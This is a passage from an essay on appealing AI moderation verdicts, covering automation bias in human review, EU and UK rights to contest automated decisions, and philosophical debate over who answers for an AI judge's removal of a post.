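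A human reviewer can do things neither model was set up to do, such as asking what the author meant, or noticing that whoever wrote the rule never considered criticism of practices and referring the question to them. But human review is expensive. A million appeals a month at five minutes each would take about 520 full-time reviewers. If a model's review costs a fifth of a cent, reviewing the same appeals would cost $2,000. A platform will probably want models to handle most appeals and people to handle the rest, so it matters a great deal which appeals reach a person and what that person does with them.

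### Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) is the best-known argument that human oversight of algorithms often fails. Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without any human, some require that officials be able to override the algorithm, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. He concluded from the available research that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies may therefore do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe enough to use. Green would require an agency to show in advance that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed form of oversight works in tests, and then to submit both findings to public review.

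In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed that a machine's answer can strongly influence people's judgment. They had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The figures for the most experienced were 82 and 46 percent, so experience helped, but even they were wrong more often than not after a bad suggestion.

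Whether reviewers see an AI's verdict before or after forming their own seems to affect their accuracy. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues asked volunteers to judge whether defendants were guilty, with help from an AI that sometimes made mistakes. Volunteers who saw a mistaken assessment before judging were less accurate than those who judged first. A platform could easily apply this finding by hiding the AI judge's label until the reviewer has recorded her own.

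In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better at the task than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. As models improve, human review may therefore add less accuracy on questions of fact. On questions of value, it is often unclear who counts as better, so the case for a human reviewer may have to rest on her authority to decide.

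The participants in these experiments saw a machine's suggestion but, unlike someone reviewing an appeal, had no complaint to consider. If the complaint is that a translation is wrong, the reviewer knows where to look, so she may do better than a radiologist who has no reason to suspect a particular image. But she may do worse if she has a quota to meet. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court thought the involvement Uber had shown was not much more than symbolic.

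Some reviewers overturn many of the decisions they review. In the spring of 2020, when the pandemic kept moderators at home, YouTube relied more on automated removal and took down over 11 million videos in three months, about twice as many as usual. Uploaders appealed about 325,000 removals, and YouTube reversed roughly half of them, up from a quarter in the previous three months. The appeals evidently caught many mistakes, but these figures don't show how many mistaken removals nobody appealed.

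American disability benefits show how much the form of review may matter. In many states, the first step after a refusal is a reconsideration, in which another examiner works mostly from the file. In recent years this has reversed roughly one refusal in seven. Applicants who persist can have a hearing before an administrative law judge, who can question them and decides the claim afresh. These judges have granted about half of the claims. Part of the difference comes from new medical evidence, lawyers, and people with weaker cases giving up, so the fresh look doesn't explain all of it.

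The reversal rate alone doesn't show how well reviewers do their job, because a high rate can result from good reviewers or bad first decisions, and a low rate from bad reviewers or good first decisions. To learn more, the platform could add posts that the panel has already decided to the reviewers' queue, some with a false AI verdict attached and others with none. If reviewers agree with the panel on 90 percent of the posts without a verdict but only 50 percent of those with a false one, they are deferring to the AI.

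*Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) found in one experiment that explanations and a chance to appeal made automated decisions seem fairer, while human oversight had no clear effect. A later study found that human involvement did have a positive effect, and that people's views also depended on who the decision-maker was, what kind of model it used and where the data came from.

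### What the law guarantees in December 2026

In Europe, the author's rights come from several laws that cover different decisions:

| Law | Reasons | A human | A reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | Yes | Yes, from the organization that decided | A right to contest, but no stated duty to reverse |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | No | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Yes | No | No |
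| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Yes, for the answer to a complaint | Yes, qualified staff must supervise | Yes, if the complaint gives sufficient grounds |
| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | Not expressly | An outside body, which need not promise a human reader | The body can find for the user but cannot bind the platform |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Information about the decision | Yes, from the organization that decided | A right to contest, but no stated duty to reverse |

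Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, a user whose post is removed has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform must reverse the removal if the complaint gives sufficient grounds to think that the post broke neither the law nor the platform's terms. It may not decide complaints solely by automated means, but the wording does not clearly rule out having staff supervise a system that answers thousands of complaints, most of which the staff never read. Someone who reported the post can use the same procedure if the platform decides to keep it. Small platforms are generally exempt.

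If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets her take the dispute to a certified body outside the company, free or for a small fee. Unlike an internal complaint, this gives her an independent review. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the platform must engage with it in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision. She can also go to court at any stage.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. It allows such decisions only when a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. Removing one post may not have a significant enough effect. In 2024, however, the Amsterdam District Court applied the article to X, formerly Twitter, which had made a user's account harder to find. He used the account for work, a fact that would help an author who earns her living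 on the platform make a similar claim.

The Court of Justice of the EU (2023) made it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by having somebody else take the last step. In that case, the German credit agency SCHUFA calculated a score and a bank refused the loan, so SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that producing the score was itself a decision if the score played a determining role in the bank's refusal. Otherwise the applicant could not get information about the score, because SCHUFA would not have to provide it and the bank would not have it. The same reasoning might cover a moderator who almost always approves the AI judge's label, though the court did not decide that.

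In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment found her a poor credit risk. When she asked the assessor for an explanation, it sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" in her case. The explanation must be clear enough for her to contest the decision, and a complex formula does not meet that standard. If the assessor claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

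The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with how the system decided. But the court also suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how much different data would have changed the result. Freiesleben and colleagues showed that such explanations usually reveal errors in similar cases and seldom prove that the decision being explained was wrong. A company could therefore follow the court's suggestion and still leave the person with little basis for challenging the decision.

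The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package to simplify data protection law. A draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council announced its agreed position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that negotiations with Parliament were next. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form.

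Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies even if a human made the final decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and helping courts apply the law, but not ordinary content moderation, so Article 86 would not help the author.

It is not entirely clear whether this right already applies. In July, the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amended *Article 113* (*Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*) keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date and postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its face it already applies. But the rule that classifies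 systems as high-risk is in the postponed part. A company could argue that until that rule applies, no system counts as high-risk and nobody can use the right. A court may have to settle this.

Since February 2026, British law has allowed most significant automated decisions under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whereas the GDPR prohibits them unless an exception applies. Stricter rules remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about religious belief. An organization that makes a significant automated decision must tell the people affected, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so a signature alone should not exempt it from these rules.

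### When explanations discourage appeals

A right to an explanation should help people appeal, but explanations can also persuade them not to. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a court case in which the judge had used AI (*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, ResponseSource, November 2026). Some participants learned how the AI worked, some learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

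The intention to appeal averaged 5.26 on a scale from 1 to 7 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked and 4.33 with an explanation of the outcome. Confidence in the reliability of the process rose from 2.82 to 4.22. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust.

The researchers present this as good news for courts, and they may be partly right. Appeals cost money and prolong disputes, and some people appeal only because nobody has told them why they lost. If an explanation shows them that the ruling was sound, everyone benefits when they decide not to appeal.

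Whether fewer appeals are a gain depends on who gives up. Suppose 100 people lose their cases, 20 of them wrongly. Without explanations, 60 would appeal, including 12 of those 20. If explanations cut the number to 40 by discouraging only people who had rightly lost, the court avoids 20 pointless appeals and can still correct 12 mistakes. If they discourage everyone equally, only 8 of the wronged people appeal, and the court loses the chance to correct 4 mistakes. The Dublin study cannot distinguish these two possibilities because it measured people's intentions after an imagined defeat, not whether the ruling was correct.

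One worrying result of the study is that a general explanation of how the AI works lowered participants' intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the outcome, even though a general explanation doesn't show whether the ruling is right. Participants may have reasoned that an appeal is less likely to succeed against a reliable process, which is sensible if the process really is reliable. But a court could produce much the same effect with a reassuring description of a bad system. Metikoš and van Domselaar raised a similar concern when they wrote about "procedural sedatives".

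A better experiment would give half the participants a ruling with a serious mistake. A good explanation should make those people more likely to appeal and the others less likely. Until an experiment shows this, courts and platforms should not treat a fall in appeals as evidence that their explanations work.

### Checking the case before the verdict

Part of the review happens before the decision in the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator process for small construction disputes. The parties can correct the tool's summary of their arguments before it drafts an award for the human arbitrator. Both parties must agree to use the tool, which the association says it developed using more than 1,500 past construction awards.

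Letting the parties check the summary is valuable because a misreading is easiest to correct before a verdict depends on it. It also answers part of the complaint in *ARIHQ*, where the parties learned of the apparent use of AI only from the award. Here, the parties know what the tool is doing and can see whether its summary of their arguments is accurate. But they confirm only the summary, and the tool could still weigh their arguments badly.

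That leaves a lot to the human arbitrator, since courts in the United States can set aside an award only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or an arbitrator exceeding his powers. An award usually stands despite an ordinary mistake of law. Yet the arbitrator receives a finished draft, and people are most likely to follow a machine when it gives them one. He would probably check the draft better if he formed a provisional view from the file before opening it. The association could also publish how often arbitrators change the outcome, though a low figure would be as ambiguous here as on a platform.

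A platform could borrow the first step and, before removing the slaughter post, show its author how the AI judge interprets it, for instance as condemning "the rite and those who perform it". She could reply that she condemned only the rite. This would delay removals, so it would not suit threats or scams, but a dispute about religious criticism can usually wait an hour.

### Whether AI could widen access to appeal

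AI could also help people appeal. When private Medicare plans in the United States refused to approve treatment in 2023, patients or their doctors appealed only about 12 percent of the refusals, according to the health policy organization KFF. The insurers fully or partly reversed about 82 percent of the refusals they reconsidered. The appealed cases were probably stronger than the rest, so a smaller share of the other refusals was probably wrong, but many people with a good case clearly never appealed. Yurrita Semperena's interviews suggest that one reason is that people rely on others to help them understand and contest a decision. A language model can read the policy, find the relevant clause and draft a letter for someone who has nobody to ask.

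*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) makes a similar but broader argument about government. Modern agencies need expertise, but expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to follow. In response, American law requires agencies to compile records and give reasons, which have grown so long that they are hard to follow too. Changing one number in an air quality standard took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble. Caputo thinks AI could let outsiders question such records with much less effort and so test an agency's assumptions and evidence, whereas courts now often check only that the paperwork exists.

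Making appeals easier to file also creates more work for whoever must answer them. If ten times as many people appeal and the number of human reviewers stays the same, each appeal gets a tenth of the attention, or a model answers it. People who already have strong evidence and can afford the better model may then gain the most. A platform could reduce this problem by grouping appeals that raise the same point and having a person decide that point carefully, once, for the whole group.

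Caputo's proposals for agencies that use AI would also help with appeals. An agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" that documents what each system is for, how it was tested and monitored, and which version the agency used. If an update to a system effectively amended the rule, the agency would have to go through a new procedure. For the platform, this would mean running a new AI judge on old posts before switching to it. If the new judge decided 8 percent of the posts about religion differently, the platform would in effect be changing its rule on demeaning posts, and campaigners and believers could reasonably expect a say.

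He also proposes that courts defer to agencies that have properly audited their AI, as they once deferred to agencies' expertise. This would save courts a lot of work, because one audit can cover thousands of decisions. But a system can pass an audit and still be wrong about a particular person, who would need a way to reopen their case. An audit also could not show whether criticizing a religious practice demeans the people who follow it, even if it showed that an AI judge treats all faiths alike. A reviewer who deferred to the audit on that question would be deferring to whoever chose the auditors' standard.

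## Who answers for an AI verdict?

Suppose the author of the slaughter post appeals, a second model gives the same verdict as the first, and the platform closes the case. Even if she accepts that the post is not coming back, she can still ask who thinks her words demeaned believers and will defend that opinion to her. There may be no such person, because two models produced the labels, ordinary software acted on them, and nobody ever formed a view of the post.

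### Character, judgment and regard

Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, distinguished three senses of "responsible". According to a review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, each involves assessing something different about a person. Attributability concerns her character, answerability her judgment, and accountability her regard for others.

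If a human moderator removes the post because animal campaigners irritate her, the removal is attributable to her, since it shows what she is like in a way that a slip of the mouse would not. She is answerable for it, since the author can sensibly ask what reasons she saw for removing it. She is also accountable, because she owed the author a fair reading and didn't give one, so the author may resent her and her employer may discipline her. A new moderator who reads the post carefully but follows a bad training manual is answerable too, though it would be harsh to blame him.

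Smith (2012), in a reply to Shoemaker also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, being responsible for something means being open in principle to a demand to justify it. Such a demand makes sense only for things that reflect a person's judgments about reasons, so it makes no sense to demand that someone justify her height. Smith treats what Shoemaker calls accountability as simply answerability in cases where someone has broken an obligation to others.

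Shoemaker and Smith disagree partly over examples. Shoemaker describes a mother who cannot stop caring about her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. He thinks her care reveals something about her, but that she has no reasons to offer for it. Smith suspects that it does rest on reasons, found in the mother's history with her son, because a mother who gave her son up at birth and never saw him again would probably not feel it. Smith admits that she sees no way to settle the matter.

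The dispute between Shoemaker and Smith makes little difference for human deciders, because a moderator's verdict is a judgment on either account. It matters more for an AI judge. If Shoemaker is right that accountability requires more than answerability does, something could be answerable for a verdict without being an appropriate target for blame. On Smith's account, that is hardly possible when the verdict wronged someone.

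Smith's notion of answerability also requires only that it make sense to demand reasons. People usually want whoever decided their case to owe them a reply.

### When the verdict is correct

Most writing about AI and responsibility starts from an accident, such as a crash or a false diagnosis. A verdict is different because whoever gives it imposes the loss on purpose. If a platform is right to remove a post, nobody deserves blame, but the author has still lost her post and perhaps some of her standing on the platform. She can ask why anyone thought the removal was right, and just telling her that it was right would be a poor answer, because she disputes that.

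Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, holds that someone must be responsible for the deaths of enemies in war, even when the killing is lawful, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who decided and why. He argues that denying them this treats the dead as vermin. Removing a post is far less serious, but it is also something done deliberately to the person who wrote it.

Even when a well-written notice gives reasons for a verdict, somebody has to be able to answer the author's follow-up questions, concede a point or promise to treat the next case alike. If the author replies that a believer made the same criticism last week and was allowed to keep her post, somebody has to say whether the two cases differ. No later event can prove a verdict like this one right, so it rests only on the reasons somebody can give for it when the author objects.

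### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He observed that responsibility for an ordinary machine depends on its operating manual. The operator learns from the manual what the machine will do, and she accepts responsibility for that by switching it on. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. Nobody could have found the fault by reading the program either, because a neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, not in a list a person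 could inspect. Some mistakes are also unavoidable when a machine learns by trial and error.

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers may have warned the army that it could do this, and in any case the machine has learned things they never taught it. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer sent the aircraft but did not choose the target, and the more freely the machine chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer. Sparrow argues that the machine can't be punished in any serious sense because it can't suffer.

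Applied to the AI judge, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a verdict only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about what she was doing.
2. The people who built and run the AI judge lacked that control and knowledge with regard to this particular verdict.
3. The AI judge is not responsible for the verdict either.
4. Somebody ought to be.

If all four claims are true, there is a responsibility gap. Matthias responds that society cannot do without learning machines, so morality and law have to change. Sparrow instead concludes that armies should not use such weapons at all. Applying Sparrow's reasoning to courts or platforms would mean not letting AI judges decide cases, however accurate they were.

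Part of Matthias's argument is weaker for an AI judge than for his lift. A language model usually stays the same between updates, and the platform can test it on a hundred thousand old posts before using it. But nobody can foresee its verdict on each new post, and Matthias thinks good overall figures don't help with this. Even if 97 percent of lifts run close to their best performance, that doesn't settle who is responsible when one fails.

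He also considers having a human expert confirm every result. He calls this solution trivial and rejects it, because people build such machines for places where no expert is available, such as a rural clinic without a pathologist. A platform has a weaker reason for not having people confirm results. It could hire more people to read posts about religion, but it uses a model mostly because people are slow and expensive.

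### Responsibility for choosing to delegate

Responsibility may not require control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist is responsible, even though he has no control over the car at that moment. He knew that he might have a seizure, could weigh this against his wish to drive, and got in anyway. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich similarly says that Sparrow's officer controls the risk of harm, even if not the harm itself.

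Sparrow and the handbook chapter draw opposite lessons from child soldiers. Sparrow argues that a child with a rifle is independent enough that his commander does not control him, yet too young to be responsible himself, so no one is responsible when he kills a civilian. According to the handbook chapter, the officer who armed the child is obviously responsible. Both seem partly right. Arming a child was a terrible act, and the officer should answer for what followed. But if a relative asks why her brother in particular was killed, the officer may not know any more than she does.

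In *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, Da Silva (2024) defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories can assign to anyone and how much people strongly feel somebody should bear. A gap can therefore exist even when several people are responsible for part of what happened.

The platform is in this position because mistakes about religious criticism are foreseeable. Suppose the company expected two in every hundred such removals to be wrong and went ahead. An executive could defend that choice by pointing to the abuse that would stay online for days if people had to read everything. That explains why the company let a model decide, but the author asked why her post demeans anyone, and the executive can't answer that. His responsibility for delegating the decision gives her someone to blame if the system is reckless, but not someone who can defend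 the verdict.

### Many hands

Another objection is that people are still responsible when a machine gives the verdict, but they are harder to identify. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in March 1987, nearly two hundred people died. A crew member was asleep while the bow doors stood open, nobody checked them, and the designers had not given the captain a warning light. The handbook chapter treats this as a problem of many hands, in which several people were responsible and it was difficult to work out how much responsibility each one had. Pettit used the same disaster as an example of a gap in responsibility, because the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to receive a penalty that matched the harm.

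*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that responsibility gaps in AI are always cases of either the problem of many hands, where many people contribute to an outcome, or the older puzzle of whether groups can be responsible. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* replies to Sparrow that a military chain of command already distributes responsibility among those who build, authorize and deploy a weapon. A platform could similarly record who wrote the rule on demeaning posts, who set the threshold and who approved the model.

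Such records would help a great deal if the removal was a blunder, for example by showing that a manager had ignored a test in which the model confused practices with people. If nobody blundered, the author would find a dozen people who each did a reasonable job and had no opinion about her post.

### Too many people to ask

Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI produces too many responsible people, not too few as the debate assumes. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she was not at fault.

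Kiener's main example comes from Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every precaution runs over a child through bad luck. It would be callous of him to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an acknowledgement, an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care, even if they already know this. Kiener calls this obligation strict answerability. Unlike strict liability in law, it does not expose the driver to punishment or a duty to pay.

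Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when someone fails to do what she had reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologize. For the driver, answering to the parents is part of the next best thing. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, not as a proof. Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident did not reflect his judgment.

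Whether a person is answerable depends on how she contributed, and her responsibility does not shrink because others share it. Suppose the AI judge and a separate word filter both order the post's removal at the same moment, and either order would have been enough. The people behind both systems are fully answerable, since the existence of the other system excuses nobody. If the filter was only a backup and never ran, the people behind it are not answerable. If the post came down only because a bad translation was combined with an unusually strict instruction, everyone behind either one is answerable, though some may have a stronger duty to reply than others.

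Kiener notes that this creates a dilemma, because asking everyone to answer is impractical and picking out a few is arbitrary and unjust. If sixty people contributed to an AI judge that removes a million posts a month, the people who wrote those posts could demand sixty million replies a month.

His account fits verdicts less well than accidents. It covers harms that people had an obligation to guard against, and a correct removal is not such a harm, because the platform meant to remove posts like this one. One could extend the account so that anyone who helps to deliberately impose a burden on someone owes her an answer. That seems reasonable, because people are owed an answer for an intended loss at least as much as for an accidental one.

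But the extended account still sets too low a standard for an answer. Kiener thinks a blameless driver may answer adequately by saying that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. That would be a strange reply from a platform to someone who wants to know why her words show contempt. Each of the sixty people can explain a threshold or a test, but none can defend the judgment, because none of them made it. Too many people are answerable for the removal in Kiener's sense, but perhaps nobody is in Smith's, because the verdict reflects no person's view of the post.

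### Gaps that may do no harm

The philosopher John Danaher argues that it is sometimes good that nobody is responsible for a decision. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs somebody. People can deny that the choice is tragic, bear the guilt of making it, or hand it to someone or something else. Danaher thinks handing it to a machine is sometimes best, because a machine feels no anguish and people may otherwise avoid doing what has to be done. For example, a hospital with one intensive-care bed and two dying patients might spare its doctors guilt by letting a machine choose who gets the bed.

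The handbook chapter adds that people hold one another responsible mainly to prevent further wrongs and to affirm the victim's dignity, and that both are possible without a culprit. An engineer can prevent further wrongs by repairing a faulty system, and mourners at a funeral can affirm that a dead soldier mattered, whether or not anyone stands trial.

These arguments are fairly convincing about blame, since punishing an engineer for an error he could not have foreseen would do the post's author little good. They are less convincing as a case that nobody has to answer for the verdict. Even in the hospital, the family of the patient who died will want to know why the machine ranked him second, and somebody should be able to tell them which considerations it weighed and why the hospital chose those. The removal of the slaughter post is also not tragic in Danaher's sense. Making that decision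 would not trouble a moderator, so the platform would spare her very little by leaving it to an AI.

Da Silva's survey helps to place these positions, along with some that bear on the rest of the problem:

| Response to the gap | Defenders | What it would mean for the removed post |
|---|---|---|
| Deny it | Himmelreich | The company controlled the risk, so it is responsible |
| Avoid creating it | Sparrow | The platform does not let an AI judge decide such posts |
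| Recognize a new responsible agent | Pettit | The company as a body is responsible, beyond what its staff are |
| Impose liability anyway | Christian List | If the AI judge cannot be responsible, someone accepts strict liability |
| Let somebody take responsibility | Kiener, David Enoch | A person at the company makes herself answerable |
| Leave some gaps open | Danaher | Nobody need be responsible, if the choice is hard enough |

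Da Silva warns that practical remedies can leave the moral problem unsolved. A law that makes a company pay for every wrongful removal compensates people, but it doesn't show that anyone at the company was responsible in the ordinary sense.

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, suggest the two sides often talk past each other because they disagree about responsibility in general. Some think people are responsible when they have certain capacities, such as control, and should be held responsible only then. Others follow the philosopher Peter Strawson and think being responsible depends on the practice of holding people responsible. Of the seven authors Oimann and Tollon examined, none both believed in responsibility gaps and took Strawson's side. This makes sense, because on this view people can adapt the practice when a new machine arrives. But a practice can also go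 wrong. If everyone began to blame small children for their parents' debts, the children would not become responsible for the debts.

### Could the AI judge answer for itself?

The simplest arrangement would be to let the author question the AI judge, which replies within seconds, at any hour and at any length she likes. When Henselmans and colleagues cross-examined models about moral verdicts, most of the models' defences held up, and a busy human moderator would probably do worse.

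According to Pettit, a company is responsible only if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options on the evidence, and has enough control to choose in light of that judgment. These conditions don't include having feelings or a body. The AI judge faces the right kind of choice and can produce arguments about it, but its control is more doubtful. If changing the name of the religion would have reversed the verdict, the AI's stated judgment didn't govern its choice. However, the federal judges who went easier on a sympathetic war criminal had the same failing, and nobody concludes that judges aren't answerable. The AI judge's failing may be worse, but the difference seems to be one of degree.

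It is unclear whether an AI judge's reply commits it to anything. Suppose it tells the author of a removed post that it would have kept the post if she had written "in my view". She adds the phrase, but a fresh run of the model, which has no record of the exchange, removes the post again. A human moderator who did this would have broken a promise, but it is not clear that the model made one.

A Canadian case shows how a company can be held responsible for what its AI tells people. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal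 called this a remarkable submission and ordered the airline to compensate him. A platform could likewise treat its AI judge's statements as its own and honour them in later cases.

Sparrow argues that docking a machine's wages, restricting its movements or destroying it would count as punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that could move people to pity it. They would also have to feel they had wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. According to the handbook chapter, too, nothing can be morally responsible if other people's reactions cannot affect it, though the chapter does not rule out that machines might one day feel something. If a surgeon replaced a person's neurons one by one with chips that did the same work, it would be hard to say when the person would stop feeling pain.

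A company can retrain a model that gave bad verdicts, and the model may then do better, but this is closer to repairing the model than to blaming it. Pettit distinguishes holding someone responsible from merely regulating their future conduct, and retraining is a form of regulation. If an AI judge could suffer, the platform would also have to ask whether it was treating the judge decently by making it read ten million abusive posts. Sparrow makes the same point about robot soldiers, which people built so that nobody would have to die.

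The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes Sparrow's complaint as the lack of an appropriate subject of punishment, but a verdict can be correct without one. A retired judge with a secure pension can still answer for her old rulings. But the AI judge has nothing at stake, which gives the author less reason to trust its reply. It can defend either side equally well, whereas a moderator who defends a silly verdict may embarrass herself in front of her colleagues.

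The AI that made a decision may no longer be available to explain it. Suppose an AI judge removes a post in March, the platform replaces the model in June, and the post's author asks about the removal in July. The new model can read the file and give reasons for the removal, but a different model made the decision. Even if she had asked in March, the run that produced the verdict would have finished before she saw the notice, and another run would have answered from the record. Human moderators also forget their decisions and rely on notes, but a moderator can still recognize a forgotten verdict as her own and regret it. Nobody has settled what would make two runs, or two versions, of a model the same decision-maker.

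Companies are better able than AI systems to answer for their decisions. A company's entire staff may leave within ten years, but the law still treats it as the same body, with the same debts and contracts. It also has its own money and people who can understand a complaint and change what the company does. List would hold AI systems responsible in the way companies are if those systems met the conditions for responsibility.

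Legislators could copy some of this and give an AI judge a legal identity and a fund to pay claims. In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) proposed five criteria for giving machines a purely legal responsibility, which would avoid the question of whether they have minds. But a company could set up an AI judge with a small fund and send every complaint there. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling firms like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

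For now, an AI judge can help with an answer much as a good clerk does, by setting out the considerations, finding similar cases and drafting a reply. But the author still needs somebody who will stand by that reply next month.

### Taking answerability for a machine's decision

Perhaps a person can volunteer to answer for an AI's verdict. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that someone of high rank agree in advance to bear responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. The prestige of the office would be her reward for taking on this risk.

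Kiener objects that nobody can make herself blameworthy by announcing that she is. Blame implies fault, so the officer can be blamed without any announcement if she was at fault, and announcing it cannot make blame fitting if she wasn't. The same holds for punishment, which expresses blame. The law could hold her liable without fault, but that would be harsh for something as grave as a war crime, when she could not foresee what she was agreeing to.

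He proposes that people take on answerability instead, and compares this to promising. A promise creates a new obligation, and it can do so because people benefit from having such claims on one another. Someone who has been harmed has a similar interest in being owed an explanation by someone, rather than merely offered one. If somebody says "I will answer for this", the harmed person gains a claim to that explanation. She can also release the speaker from the obligation, which gives her some control over what happens next.

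Kiener argues that only people who took part in developing or using an AI system can take responsibility for its verdict. A stranger who offered to answer for the slaughter verdict would only insult the author. Kiener thinks a participant's offer is worth more the closer they were to the outcome and the more their contribution mattered. They can make the offer before or after the harm.

Some philosophers reply that responsibility cannot come from nowhere. Kiener's later claim that many people are already answerable helps him meet this objection. When one of the sixty steps forward, she creates no new responsibility, but she gives the author permission to direct questions to her alone, which would otherwise have been unfair.

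A voluntary system doesn't work if nobody volunteers, so Kiener would allow institutions to make answerability a condition of certain jobs. This is less harsh than Champagne and Tonkens's scheme, because the job-holder owes explanations and perhaps an apology but does not accept blame for things she could not help.

British government has long worked in a similar way. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English Court of Appeal accepted that officials may take decisions in a minister's name without asking him, partly because the minister must answer to Parliament for what they do. The minister may not hear of a case until a member of Parliament asks about it. He then sends for the file and either defends the decision or has it changed.

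The head of policy could do the same for the AI judge. If the author's question reached him, he would read her post, the rule and the record, and decide whether he agreed with the verdict. If he agreed, the verdict would then reflect a person's judgment, and she would have someone to argue with. If he disagreed, he would restore the post. Without that power, he would be little more than a spokesman. He could not do this for a million posts a month, but he could appoint people to do it for the few thousand authors who persist.

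Article 12 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a point of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools, but it does not require the person who replies to know anything about the verdict or to defend it.

### When a signature only absorbs the blame

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the employee behind the wheel, was supposed to take over if necessary but had been looking at a phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to stay off while Uber's own software was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one, but prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company.

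In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the kind of position Vasquez was in. She compares it to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organization behind it, because the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system she had little control over. Elish's cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447, where early accounts focused on the errors of the operators and pilots.

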